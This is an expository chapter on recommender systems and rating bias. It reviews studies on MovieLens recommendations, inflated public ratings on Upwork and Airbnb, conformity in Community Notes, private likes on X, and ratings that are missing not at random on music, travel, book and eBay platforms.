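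Hiding the averages until a quiz had five ratings did not help, because those ratings still came from people with different tastes. Sales drifted towards whichever quiz reached five ratings first.

Age is an unusually convenient way to divide people here, because the researchers chose quizzes that split people by age and knew everyone's age group. A film site doesn't know in advance what separates people who love a horror film from people who hate it. Collaborative filtering doesn't need a label like age, but if a site filters by a label unrelated to taste, each reader gets fewer ratings that are no more relevant than before.

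### Do personal predictions carry information?

People may watch a recommended film only because the site brought it to their attention. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate this effect, which they call exposure, from the effect of what people learn from the recommendation. They ran their experiment on MovieLens. The site suits this purpose because it is non-commercial and doesn't show films, so it gains nothing from steering people towards particular ones.

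For each member, the researchers ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided the list into consecutive sets of three. They randomly assigned one film from each set to a control group, one to an exposure-only group and one to a recommendation group, so the groups had nearly the same predicted appeal to that member. Films in the exposure-only and recommendation groups could appear in a survey that asked how the member expected to rate them and how sure they were. The survey showed each film's title and poster but not the site's prediction. Only films in the recommendation group could also appear, with their predicted ratings, among the eight "top picks" on the home page.

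The main analysis covers 1,006 members over about six months in 2021. These figures are for sets of three in which at least one film appeared in the survey or the top picks.

| Group | Survey | Top picks | Share of films watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | Yes | No | 1.4% |
| Recommendation | Yes | Yes | 3.2% |

Exposure therefore added 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation added another 1.8. The table counts a film as watched only if there is evidence that the member watched it recently. If any new rating counts as a viewing, exposure adds 1.1 points and recommendation another 1.3. This looser count probably overstates the effect of exposure, because the survey invited people to rate films they might have seen years earlier. Recommended films also appeared an extra time on the home page, so some of the 1.8 points may be due to exposure.

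Members were more likely to watch films that, in the survey, they expected to like and felt sure about. Each extra star of expected rating was associated with a viewing rate about one percentage point higher, and the rate was two to three points higher for the most certain answers than for the least certain. But recommending a film had no detectable effect on these beliefs on average. It changed them only when the member had been unsure, and for the least certain members, the estimates imply that expected ratings moved only about 0.05 stars closer to the site's prediction.

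Going by the link between beliefs and viewing, changes that small would add only one or two tenths of a percentage point, far less than 1.8. The researchers partly explain the gap by noting that they could ask again only about films the member still hadn't watched, so the data missed changes of mind in people who were persuaded straight away. Recommendation also increased how often members opened a film's details page, by 4.5 percentage points from 1.2%, while exposure alone had no such effect. Members who opened the page ended up about 0.19 stars closer to the prediction than those who didn't, although the study didn't randomise who opened it. It seems likely that many people saw a recommendation, read about the film and then decided to watch it.

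In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, a later version of the study, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) conclude that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced members. That seems right as an explanation of why people followed the recommendations, but it does not show that they enjoyed those films more than the ones they would have found on their own.

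Evidence of better choices has to come from elsewhere. The test by Chen and colleagues provides some, since the recommenders' predictions correlated with members' later ratings. *How do recommendations help consumer search products* (2023) reports a field experiment in online retail, where recommendations increased purchases mainly by helping shoppers find products they valued more, and less by making the site easier to navigate. The benefit was larger in categories where tastes varied more, which is where an average rating is least useful.

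### Asking about films people have not seen

MovieLens later made its questions about unseen films a regular part of the site. From March 2023 to May 2024, members' home pages included a row of eight films, as described in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024). Members who hadn't seen a film could give the rating they expected, from half a star to five stars, and say how sure they were. Of these films, three came at random from a pool chosen each month, four came from the hundred films in that pool with the highest predicted ratings for that member, and one was a recent release.

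These answers provide information that ordinary rating data lacks. If Dev has never rated a romantic comedy, he may expect to hate them or he may have no idea whether he would like them, and a recommendation is much more useful in the second case. The dataset also includes the members' full rating histories and the recommendations they saw. Researchers can use it to measure how surprising a recommendation was, or to predict what people would have watched without one.

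The 2021 experiment supports Chen and colleagues' finding that people's expectations are fairly accurate. Expectations accounted for 46% of the variation in 402 later ratings. Members who had said they were certain missed by about 0.3 stars on average, and the least certain missed by nearly 0.9. But these were films that people went on to watch, so the figures don't show how well anyone can judge the films they avoid.

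About 3 million requests produced only 28,457 stated expectations from 3,199 people, while 19,182 people never gave one. The median member who answered at least once responded to about 3% of requests. The choice of film seems to have mattered little, since response rates were unrelated to a film's popularity or to how much other people's ratings of it varied. Which people answered is a bigger problem. The site logged every unanswered request, so researchers can compare the rating histories of frequent and occasional responders, but they can't recover what the people who never answered expected. The dataset also has little evidence on how recommendations change people's minds, because for the average member only 9.5% of the recorded expectations concern films that the site also recommended to them.

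### What personalising the ratings fixes

The average of everyone's ratings can't exceed the ceiling of $\sqrt{w}$, because it estimates only the shared part of an item's value. A personal prediction also estimates $t_{ui}$, so it can do better where tastes follow a pattern. This solves group A's problem with the horror film, but it works less well for people who have rated few items or whose tastes are unlike anyone else's.

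Personalising ratings doesn't correct misreported ones, and it can make the errors worse when people with similar tastes also have similar reasons to misreport. Suppose everyone in group A gives documentaries an extra star because their friends can see their scores, and nobody in group B does. If both groups rate documentaries equally often, the pooled average is half a star too high, but the average of group A's ratings alone, which a personalised site would show to group A, is a full star too high.

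## Do people rate differently when others can see the rating?

Group A's extra star for documentaries is imaginary, but something like it has appeared on a large online labour market. Clients there hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry, and for a while the site asked them to judge each job twice, once publicly and once privately. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) compares the two sets of answers. It doesn't name the site, but *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) identifies it as Upwork.

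### Two questions about one job

When a contract ends, the client scores the freelancer from 1 to 5 on skills, quality of work, availability, punctuality, communication and cooperation. The site combines the six scores into one, which counts toward the average on the freelancer's profile. Freelancers rate their clients too. Neither side can see the other's rating until both have submitted one or 14 days have passed, so a freelancer can't retaliate against a bad rating by giving one in return.

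The private question was "Would you hire this freelancer again, if you had a similar project?" The site told clients it would use the answers only for its own evaluations and would not show them to freelancers or other clients.

| Private answer | Share of clients | Gave 4 or more stars in public | Gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28.4% | 15.7% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69% | 34.3% |
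| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96% | 71.3% |
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | Almost all | 95.7% |

Of the clients who would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public, and 23.9% gave more than four. The 2019 working paper by Filippas, Horton and Golden also reports the 28.4% figure. Clients who answered "probably not" were even more likely to give at least four stars. Across both groups, about half of the clients gave at least four stars, and they made up roughly 8% of all clients.

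Conversely, almost nobody who would definitely rehire a freelancer gave them fewer than four stars. Careless answers would produce mismatches in both directions, so carelessness is unlikely to explain this one-sided pattern.

The private question differs from the public one, though. A client may find a freelancer skilled, punctual and polite but not want to rehire them, perhaps because the freelancer charged too much. Some of the 28.4% were probably honest both times. That explanation is less plausible for the 15.7% who gave nearly perfect marks, including for quality of work, to someone they would definitely not hire again. The gap also can't be measured in stars, because the two answers use different scales.

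### Better work or lower standards?

The average public score on the site rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. (Filippas and colleagues say this took six years, but the data they plot cover more than nine.) Freelancers may have improved, the site may have got better at matching them with clients, or clients may have lowered their standards. Filippas and colleagues call the last of these reputation inflation, a rise in scores that doesn't come from greater satisfaction.

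They used private feedback to distinguish between the explanations. In June 2014 the site replaced the rehiring question with a private score from 0 to 10 for how likely the client was to recommend the freelancer. Over the next nine months the average private score fell while the average public score rose slightly, and relative to their starting points the two ended 3.5 percentage points apart. The same clients gave both scores for the same contracts, so an influx of better freelancers or more easily pleased clients can't explain the divergence.

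Nine months is only a small part of the record, so Filippas and colleagues turned to the written reviews, which go back to the beginning. They trained a program on reviews from a short early period to predict a client's star score from the text of the review. They then ran it on all the later reviews to estimate what each would have scored under the early standards. Actual scores rose from 3.96 stars at the start of 2006 to 4.86 at the start of 2016, but the predicted scores reached only 4.25. They attribute the 0.61-star difference, which they calculate as 67.7% of the total rise, to lower standards.

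Filippas, Horton and Golden regard their estimate as a minimum, because the wording of reviews inflates as well. One client described a freelancer's work as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But the estimate could also be too high. Text is an imperfect guide to satisfaction, so a program trained on it makes predictions that stay close to the average of its training period. If clients became a full star happier, the program might predict a rise of only half a star, and the other half would look like inflation. The researchers put the share of the rise due to lower standards at 35% to 45% or more in the 2017 version of the study, and at more than half in the 2019 version.

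A simpler comparison doesn't rely on the program. Filippas and colleagues compared the star ratings that accompanied identical sentences in reviews from 2008 and 2015. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Scores accompanying common phrases of praise also rose, though they had less room to do so. Happier clients might shift these numbers a little, but hardly by a whole star for terrible work. It seems safe to say that standards fell substantially, though the exact amount is less certain.

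The published version of the study, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), reports that average seller ratings rose substantially in all five marketplaces examined: the main labour market, a rival labour market, a home-sharing site, a durable-goods rental site and a local services site. The 2020 version separates changes in raters' standards from changes in their satisfaction only for the main labour market, so some of the increase elsewhere may be real improvement.

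### Why scores rise and where they stop

Filippas and colleagues explain rating inflation with a model that has only two scores, good and bad. A fraction $\theta$ of freelancers are strong and the rest are weak. Strong freelancers do good work with probability $q_H$, and weak ones with a lower probability $q_L$. The client sees the work and posts a score. The next client sees only that score, uses it to judge how likely the freelancer is to be strong, and pays the work's expected value. A bad score therefore costs the freelancer $\Delta w$, the difference between pay after a good score and pay after a bad one.

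After good work, clients simply say so. After bad work, client $i$ gets some benefit $b$ from telling the truth but also feels a fraction $c_i$ of the freelancer's loss. The client might feel guilty, or might expect complaints. The client posts a good score anyway if

$$b \le c_i \, \Delta w$$

The size of $\Delta w$ depends on what other clients do. If a fraction $p$ of them are honest about bad work, and a fraction $k$ of all work is bad, then

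$$\Delta w(p) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_H-q_L)^2}{k - pk^2}$$

In the paper's example, half of freelancers are strong. Strong freelancers do good work 80% of the time and weak ones do good work 20% of the time, so half of all work is bad. If a piece of good work is worth 1, the formula gives these values.

| Clients who are honest about bad work | Pay after a good score | Pay after a bad score | Cost of a bad score | Share of scores that are good |
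|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 50% |
| Half | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 75% |
| None | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 100% |

In this example, the benefit of honesty is 0.12, and clients range evenly from those who feel none of the freelancer's loss to those who feel all of it. If everyone starts out honest, a bad score costs the freelancer 0.36, and every client who feels more than a third of that loss would rather lie. As lying spreads, a good score becomes weaker evidence of a strong freelancer, so pay after a good score falls. Lying stops spreading when half of clients lie. By then 75% of scores are good, up from 50%, although the quality of the work has not changed. If clients got no benefit from honesty, all of them would lie and the scores would carry no information.

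The model fits the site's history in that scores rose fastest at first (by 0.53 stars in 2007 alone) and then levelled off. In the table, however, a bad score carries a smaller penalty as lying spreads, which limits inflation rather than reinforcing it.

The paper's written argument runs in the opposite direction and depends on having more than two possible scores. When the average is 3.74, a 4 is mildly positive, so a client who wants to spare a mediocre freelancer can give a 4. Once many clients do this, the average rises above 4, a 4 starts to put off future clients, and sparing a freelancer takes a 4.5. Each lenient score raises the level below which a score does damage, until most scores are 5, the maximum. The extra star for "terrible" work fits this account well. The formal model leaves out this escalation because its bad score always means bad work, however many people are lying.

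Clustering at 5 harms a recommender more than the overall rise in ratings does, because the user bias term $b_u$ can correct for a user who rates everything higher by the same amount. When excellent and merely adequate work both get a 5, no correction to the ratings can recover the difference.

### What happened when the private scores became public

In March 2015 the site announced that it would show a new average, based on the private scores, on each freelancer's profile. This meant that a low private score could harm a freelancer. But the site updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so freelancers generally couldn't tell which client had given which score.

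Private scores began to rise immediately. Scores predicted from the written reviews, which had tracked them closely until then, barely moved. Across 899,842 contracts, the actual scores rose by 0.13 points relative to the predicted ones on the ten-point scale. Filippas and colleagues prefer an estimate that compares each client with their own earlier behaviour and leaves out the heaviest users. It shows an immediate jump of 0.07 points, followed by a rise of 0.01 points a month.

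These are small changes in an average that was already above 9, but the rise is evidence that clients inflate scores partly out of kindness, which hiding their names doesn't remove. In surveys by the platform, clients had mentioned both fear of an angry reply from the freelancer and reluctance to damage someone's livelihood. Only the second gave clients much reason to change their answers, because the freelancer still couldn't identify them.

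The study had no comparison group of freelancers whose scores stayed private, so its evidence depends on the written reviews being a fair benchmark. Filippas and colleagues also point out that freelancers may have started telling clients how much the new score mattered, in which case clients would have been responding to requests as well as to their own consciences.

### Hosts and guests on Airbnb

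Airbnb also asks guests for both a public rating, with stars and a written review, and an anonymous answer to whether they would recommend the place. An early draft of *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews* (Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues, 2015) covers about 60,000 trips from May and June 2014. About 97% of the guests who left a review recommended the place, and 74% gave it five stars. Of those who did not recommend it, just over 20% gave four or five stars, including 6% who gave five.

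That last figure isn't far below the 28.4% in the labour market, but so few guests were unhappy that these cases amount to about one review in 200, compared with about one in 13 in the labour market. The comparison is rough because the private questions differ, but it suggests that most of Airbnb's five-star ratings came from satisfied guests.

Until May 2014, Airbnb published each review immediately, so a guest who criticised the host first could get a bad review in return. Airbnb then ran an experiment in which it hid reviews of randomly chosen hosts until both guest and host had written one or 14 days had passed. It kept publishing reviews immediately for a control group.

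Hiding the reviews made little difference to the scores. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports that the share of guests' ratings with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of their reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. Holtz and Fradkin put the fall in guests' average rating at 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star. The change was small partly because removing the chance to retaliate had opposing effects on ratings. Guests gave more three- and four-star ratings, but 31% fewer one-star ratings, since they could no longer punish a host for a critical review. More people also wrote reviews, so some of the change may come from a different mix of raters.

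An earlier laboratory test of the same idea cut five-star ratings by 7.7 percentage points, according to Fradkin and colleagues. That is about five times the effect on Airbnb. Fradkin writes in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that he and his colleagues detected no effect on market outcomes even with large samples, so the change did not measurably help people find better places to stay.

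The experiment tested the effect of fearing a bad review in return, not the effect of having an audience. Hosts and everyone else still found out what each guest had written. In the group with hidden reviews, some guests still publicly praised what they would not recommend in private. The labour market had also withheld ratings in this way from the start, and its scores still inflated.

How personal the stay had been did predict the mismatch. When the same host let both whole homes and single rooms, guests who stayed in a room were more likely to give four or five stars to a place they would not recommend. The mismatch also became less common once a casual host began letting several properties. Fradkin and colleagues suggest that guests feel sympathy or obligation towards someone they have met. This agrees with the evidence from the labour market. Because the comparisons are between stays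 with the same host, the pattern doesn't depend on different kinds of host attracting different guests.

### Audiences that don't push scores up

Clients and guests have someone to be kind to, but a person reviewing a product may care more about looking discerning to other readers. In experiments Ann Schlosser published in 2005, people who had read someone else's negative review lowered their public evaluations but not their private ones. So the audience effect, $A_{ui}$ in the earlier breakdown of a rating, can be negative.

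The gap between public ratings and private attitudes can also differ between groups of people. Andreas Bayerl and colleagues reported in 2024 that women give higher public ratings than men on average, although their private attitudes are similar. Such a difference may arise because some people soften their scores, or because some who disliked a product don't post a rating. It would distort recommendations mainly if it were larger for some kinds of product than for others.

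Ratings can also shift towards whatever the majority thinks. In Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system decides which notes to publish by matrix factorisation, using almost the same formula as film recommenders. The taste term represents a rater's ideological position, and a note appears only if its item term $b_i$, which represents broad helpfulness, reaches a threshold.

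In September 2022 the site began scoring the raters too. A rater gains points for agreeing with the eventual verdict on a note and loses points for disagreeing, and new members need enough points before they can write notes of their own. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, model the effect of this with a rater who reports

$$a = \rho r + (1-\rho) m$$

where $r$ is the rater's honest judgement, $m$ is the verdict they expect and $\rho$ is the weight they give to their own view. Suppose a rater thinks a note is unhelpful (0) but expects the verdict to be helpful (1). With $\rho = 0.7$, they report 0.3. The distortion is $(1-\rho)(m-r)$, so it is zero for someone who already agrees with the majority and largest for someone who strongly disagrees. The people whose ratings would tell the system most are the ones it pushes hardest to change them.

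The data from before and after the change fit this prediction. The share of raters on the minority side of the ideological scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved towards the centre on average, although the margins of error overlap widely. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between a rater's ideological match with a note and their rating of it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

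Conformity is a plausible explanation for these results, but other things changed too. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and the company changed hands that October. The formula's error in predicting the following week's ratings also rose by 76%, so the correlation may have weakened partly because the model fitted worse as new raters and notes came in. Alimohammadi and colleagues describe their comparisons between topics as descriptive. However, they find that long-standing raters shifted more than those who joined after the change, which is some evidence that the penalty itself mattered.

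### Private likes on X

X also made a change that should have revealed any large audience effect. On 12 June 2024, it hid each person's likes from everyone except that person and the liked post's author. If people had been holding back from liking risky posts for fear of being seen, likes on those posts should have gone up.

Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *When "Likers" Go Private*, checked this with 154,122 posts by 1,068 accounts, from eight weeks before likes became private to four weeks after. They classified 807 accounts as risky to endorse publicly. These belonged to politicians, political influencers, people listed as extremists by a civil rights group, and performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. The other 261 belonged to actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. Likes on the risky accounts' posts rose by 1.0% relative to likes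 on the others (95% confidence interval −2.3% to +4.3%). They fell by 1.0% relative to reposts of the same posts, which remained public (95% confidence interval −2.5% to +0.5%).

The researchers also asked 203 American users of X to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if their likes were public and if they were private. For six contentious topics, including abortion, immigration and gun control, the average answer was 3.3 to 5.1 points higher when likes were private. Answers about art and hunger charities showed no clear change. Chuai and colleagues conclude that hiding likes has a limited effect on behaviour, and a smaller one than people say it would have.

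The same people answered the public and private versions of the survey, so the effect is best measured as the change within each person, which was statistically significant for all six topics. The paper describes the effect as too small to show up in the group averages because the confidence intervals for public and private likes overlap. A better reason for caution is that people who answer both versions together can easily guess that privacy is supposed to matter.

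The data on actual likes rule out a large effect but not a smaller one. The survey answers imply that people would be about 11% more willing to like a contentious post in private, and an 11% increase in likes on the risky accounts relative to the others would be far outside the confidence interval. But nearly half of the people surveyed had not heard of the change before the survey. Privacy also made them about 7% more willing to like posts on pop culture, and most of the comparison accounts belonged to actors, singers and gamers. If likes on those accounts also went up, the expected difference between the groups is only about 4%, or 2% if half of users knew about the change. The study could not have distinguished a 2% difference from zero. Chuai and colleagues say that an equivalence test shows a true null within ±1%, but the confidence interval extends well beyond those limits.

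The comparison with reposts is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the other accounts, but it has two problems. Likes and reposts had already diverged by more than 4% in two of the weeks before the change. And if extra likes led X to show a post to more people, reposts would also have increased, hiding the effect.

Even if the number of likes did not change at all, most of the audience effect would remain untested. The change hid likes only from onlookers. The person who posted can still see who liked the post, so people have the same reason as before to like a friend's post to please the friend. Likes also have no low setting, so the study can't show whether people give high scores to avoid giving low ones. Finally, privacy may encourage people to like posts they would be embarrassed to endorse publicly, while discouraging likes meant for others to see. If these two effects cancelled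 out, the total would stay flat even though each person's likes had become a better guide to their own taste. A recommender would benefit from that, but counting likes per post could not detect it.

### Where an audience matters most

Ratings are most clearly inflated when the person being rated needs the work. A freelancer has few ratings, so each one moves the average, and clients can easily hire someone else. The client has dealt with the freelancer directly and knows that a 3 could lose the freelancer jobs. Drivers are in a similar position. Filippas and colleagues cite a study in which nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 had a perfect rating.

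A mass-produced toaster is at the other extreme. One more bad review among thousands harms nobody in particular, the buyer has never met the manufacturer, and a reviewer with a made-up username has little reputation to protect. In the model, $c_i$ is close to zero, so people tell the truth even if they benefit only slightly from it. Filippas and colleagues expect little inflation for products and films for this reason, and they note that scores for these are lower and more spread out.

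That last observation is weak evidence by itself, because people may be more satisfied with one kind of thing than another. For example, about 75% of Airbnb reviews gave five stars, compared with 44% on Expedia and 31% on TripAdvisor. Kindness to hosts probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Fradkin and colleagues estimate that Airbnb's share would still be well above 44% without the biases they studied. They suggest that guests may expect different things from a spare room and a hotel, and that reviews on hotel sites may come mainly from people with extreme experiences. The hosts who let both rooms and whole homes are better evidence that personal contact matters, because the same person is being rated in both cases.

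Many items fall between the freelancer and the toaster. A restaurant is a business, but its owner may read every review and recognise the diner. A first-time novelist with only six ratings will notice a seventh. Films by large studios are closer to the toaster. The remaining motive for those films is how the rating makes the rater look, which matters only if people they know can see it. None of these studies randomly varied who could see a film rating, so designers of a film recommender can't apply the 28.4% figure from the labour market or assume that their own ratings err on the generous side.

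## Whose opinions are missing from the ratings?

Even honest ratings can mislead, because people choose what to watch and then whether to rate it, and either choice may depend on how much they like the film.

Suppose 1,000 people hear a song on a music service. If all of them rated it, the mean would be 2.9 stars, but most don't rate it.

| Rating the listener would give | Listeners | Chance of rating | Ratings received | Ratings received ÷ chance |
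|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2% | 10 | 500 |
| 3 | 300 | 1% | 3 | 300 |
| 5 | 200 | 10% | 20 | 200 |

The service receives 33 ratings with a mean of 3.9, a full star too high. A bigger audience wouldn't help, because a million listeners would supply 33,000 ratings with the same mean. The last column shows a possible remedy. Only one in fifty of the listeners who would give a 2 submits a rating, so each 2 in the log can stand for 50 people. Each 3 stands for 100 people and each 5 for 10. With these weights, the mean is 2.9 again.

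But the service has to know those chances, and the log doesn't contain them. The same 33 ratings could have come from an audience with a true mean of 3.9 in which everyone had a 3.3% chance of rating.

### Missing at random and not at random

Ratings are missing completely at random if the chance that one is missing has nothing to do with anybody's opinions. "Missing at random" is a weaker condition, despite its name, because the chance may depend on ratings the platform has, but not on the ones it lacks. For example, jazz fans might seldom rate rock songs. If the platform can recognise jazz fans from their other ratings, and their opinion of a particular rock song doesn't affect whether they rate it, a model that uses those other ratings can safely ignore why the rest are missing. Ratings are missing not at random if the chance still depends on the missing ratings themselves.

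This biases training, because matrix factorisation minimises squared error over known ratings. With no other information about these listeners, a model's best prediction by that measure is 3.9. It also biases testing, because the builders test the model on ratings held back from the same log. On the 33 ratings received, predicting 3.9 for everyone gives an RMSE of 1.38 and predicting 2.9 gives 1.71, so 3.9 scores better. Over all 1,000 listeners, 2.9 is clearly better, with an RMSE of 1.14 compared with 1.51 for 3.9.

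*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) constructed a more alarming case. It used MovieLens data to fill in a complete table of film ratings, then revealed about 5% of them, with 4- and 5-star ratings 64 times as likely to be revealed as 1-star ratings. It then compared two sets of predictions that were correct except for a number of false 5s, which the first set gave to films whose true rating was 1 and the second to films whose true rating was 4. The first set had the larger average error over the whole table (0.102 stars, against 0.026) but the smaller one on the revealed ratings (0.011, against 0.173), so an ordinary test would have favored the model that recommends films people hate.

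### Ten random songs

A platform can find out what it is missing by asking people to rate items that they didn't choose. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) describes a study that did this on LaunchCast, a Yahoo! Music radio service where listeners could rate songs to influence what their station played. The study had 35,786 participants over three weeks in 2006. Each answered a survey and rated ten songs chosen at random from a pool of 1,000, and could play a thirty-second clip of each song before rating it. The main comparison covers the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs from the pool in ordinary use.

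Ratings of 4 and 5 were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs the same people had chosen to rate. Marlin and colleagues used 400 of the participants to estimate how likely an opinion was to appear in the ordinary log. The table compares those estimates with what people said in the survey about their habits, matching "hate" to 1 star and "love" to 5.

| Opinion of the song | 1 (hate) | 2 (don't like) | 3 (neutral) | 4 (like) | 5 (love) |
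|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the log contains the rating | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |
| Say they rate such songs "very often" | 77.6% | 64.2% | 36.5% | 72.6% | 93.9% |

A rating of 5 was about 16 times as likely to appear in the log as a rating of 1. Yet most people said they very often rate songs they hate. Both could be true, because the survey asked about songs people had heard, and the station tried to play songs they would like. Many of the missing low ratings are probably for songs the station never played for them.

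Marlin and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between random and chosen songs does not by itself prove that ratings were missing not at random, since people's other ratings might account for it. But 64.85% of participants said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it, which is hard to reconcile with the weaker condition that ratings were missing at random.

*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) looked at 2,361 of Yahoo's heavier raters and found a similar contrast, though the ratings were distributed differently. When these people chose the songs, their most common rating was 1, followed by 5. When the songs were random, 1 was still the most common, but high ratings were very rare. So people who rate a lot do record their dislikes, but their favourites are still heavily overrepresented.

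In about 1,700 cases, a person had rated the same song both in the study and in ordinary use, and the two ratings largely agreed. If people had been misreporting their opinions in ordinary use but not in the study, the ratings should have differed. The error on LaunchCast therefore seems to have come more from which people rated which songs than from people misstating their opinions. That makes sense, because a false rating there would mainly spoil the listener's own station.

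The agreement is limited evidence, because a person who misreports in the same way both times will also agree with themselves. The 1,700 cases cover only songs that people had once chosen to rate, so they can't show whether a thirty-second clip of an unfamiliar song gets a lower rating than the whole song would. If it does, part of the difference in ratings between random and chosen songs comes from the clips.

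Marlin and colleagues also tested whether modelling the missing ratings improves predictions. They trained on about 218,000 ordinary ratings from 10,000 people and tested on 50,000 ratings of random songs. Their basic model groups listeners with similar tastes and ignores the missing ratings. Its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. With more groups, it fit the ordinary ratings better but did slightly worse on the random songs. The same kind of model was off by only 0.71 stars when it used the chances in the table above to account for missing ratings.

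That gain of over 40% depended on the 400 people whose random ratings supplied the chances. When the program had to learn the chances along with everything else, most of the gain disappeared, even with a strong hint about the right values. The program tended to estimate that almost every missing rating was a 2. The same problem arose with the 33 ratings, where the log is consistent with more than one explanation of what the people who left no rating thought.

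### The quiet middle

LaunchCast listeners said they were least likely to rate songs they felt neutral about. Reviewers elsewhere seem to behave the same way. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that, on most of them, a majority of reviews were at the top of the scale, some were at the bottom and few were in between.

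The pattern alone doesn't show that people with moderate opinions stay silent, because most experiences might be very good or very bad. Schoenmueller and colleagues therefore looked for situations in which people are less selective about what they review. *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) describes two of the tests from an earlier version of the Schoenmueller study. People who review often, and so presumably skip fewer of their purchases, post less extreme reviews. In an experiment, participants also wrote less extreme reviews when told to review the last product they had used than when they could pick any past purchase.

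The experiment is the more convincing of the two, since frequent reviewers may differ from other people in taste or temperament as well as in selectiveness. According to Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, the researchers suggest that platforms correct their averages by giving frequent reviewers more weight. This would bring in more moderate opinions, but it would also make the averages depend more on the tastes of people who review often.

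Most explanations assume that strong opinions are more rewarding to share. Brandes and colleagues suggest instead that people with moderate experiences forget, or lose interest, sooner. In their model, a customer who hasn't yet posted does so with probability $r$ in each period, and otherwise drops out for good with probability $\phi$. The share who ever post is

$$\frac{r}{1-(1-\phi)(1-r)}$$

Suppose customers with moderate and extreme experiences have the same 10% chance of posting each week, but 30% of the moderate group drop out each week, compared with 10% of the extreme group. Then 27% of the moderate group eventually post, compared with 53% of the extreme group.

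The researchers tested the idea with a European travel site, which sent customers a reminder to review their hotel one, two, five or nine days after the trip. This let them compare customers who had been home for the same number of days but had or hadn't yet received the reminder. Those who had received it wrote 10% fewer extreme reviews. In the researchers' model, a reminder would make extreme reviews relatively more common if the rival explanations were right. If forgetting is the main problem, a reminder can recover some opinions that a platform might otherwise have to pay for. But most of the extreme reviews remained, so forgetting may not be the only cause.

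### Fans buy first

A new book has another kind of gap in its ratings, because most of the people who will eventually read it haven't bought it yet. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, followed the Amazon ratings of 2,203 hardbacks published between 2000 and early 2004. The average rating fell significantly over time for 70.81% of the books and rose for 18.20%. Across the whole sample, the average $T$ weeks after publication was roughly

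$$3.89 + 0.42\,e^{-0.156T}$$

A typical book's average rating started 0.42 stars above its long-run level and lost half of that excess in about four and a half weeks. Each average includes all the reviews so far, so the new reviews must have been lower than the average.

Li and Hitt attribute the decline in ratings to an author's fans buying first. Ratings were more likely to decline if the author had already published many hardbacks, which supports this explanation. Early praise from the author's friends can't explain much of the decline, because dropping each book's first five reviews barely changed the results. A change in which buyers post reviews could also contribute, and the data don't include the opinions of buyers who wrote nothing.

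Many readers apparently didn't allow for this early enthusiasm. Of the 1,560 books with falling ratings, 427 had ratings that dipped below their long-run average before recovering, typically between the sixth and nineteenth weeks. Li and Hitt think that early praise attracted people who were never likely to enjoy the book, and that their disappointed reviews caused the dip. In data on 1,290 books, a temporary excess of 0.23 stars in ratings also went with 12% higher sales, about the same increase as that associated with a $4.71 price cut on a $17.24 book.

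Fans' ratings may bias a recommender less than they bias a public average. If the early buyers rated the author's previous books, a model can learn that they like this author and attribute part of their enthusiasm to the taste term $p_u \cdot q_i$ rather than to the book's general appeal, $b_i$. In that case the ratings are close to missing at random, because the reason for the gaps is in the log. The model can't make this adjustment for a first novel or a buyer with no history.

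### Silence on eBay

Unhappy buyers on eBay often don't rate the seller. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis documented this in 2015, after eBay had stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, so fear of retaliation can't be the whole reason. If satisfied buyers are more willing to rate, a sale without a rating is mild evidence that something went wrong. Nosko and Tadelis therefore proposed calculating a seller's positive ratings as a share of all sales, including unrated ones.

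Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales and received one negative rating. The first has 80 positive ratings and the second has 50. Their scores are nearly the same when calculated as a share of ratings (98.8% and 98.0%), but far apart when calculated as a share of sales (80% and 50%).

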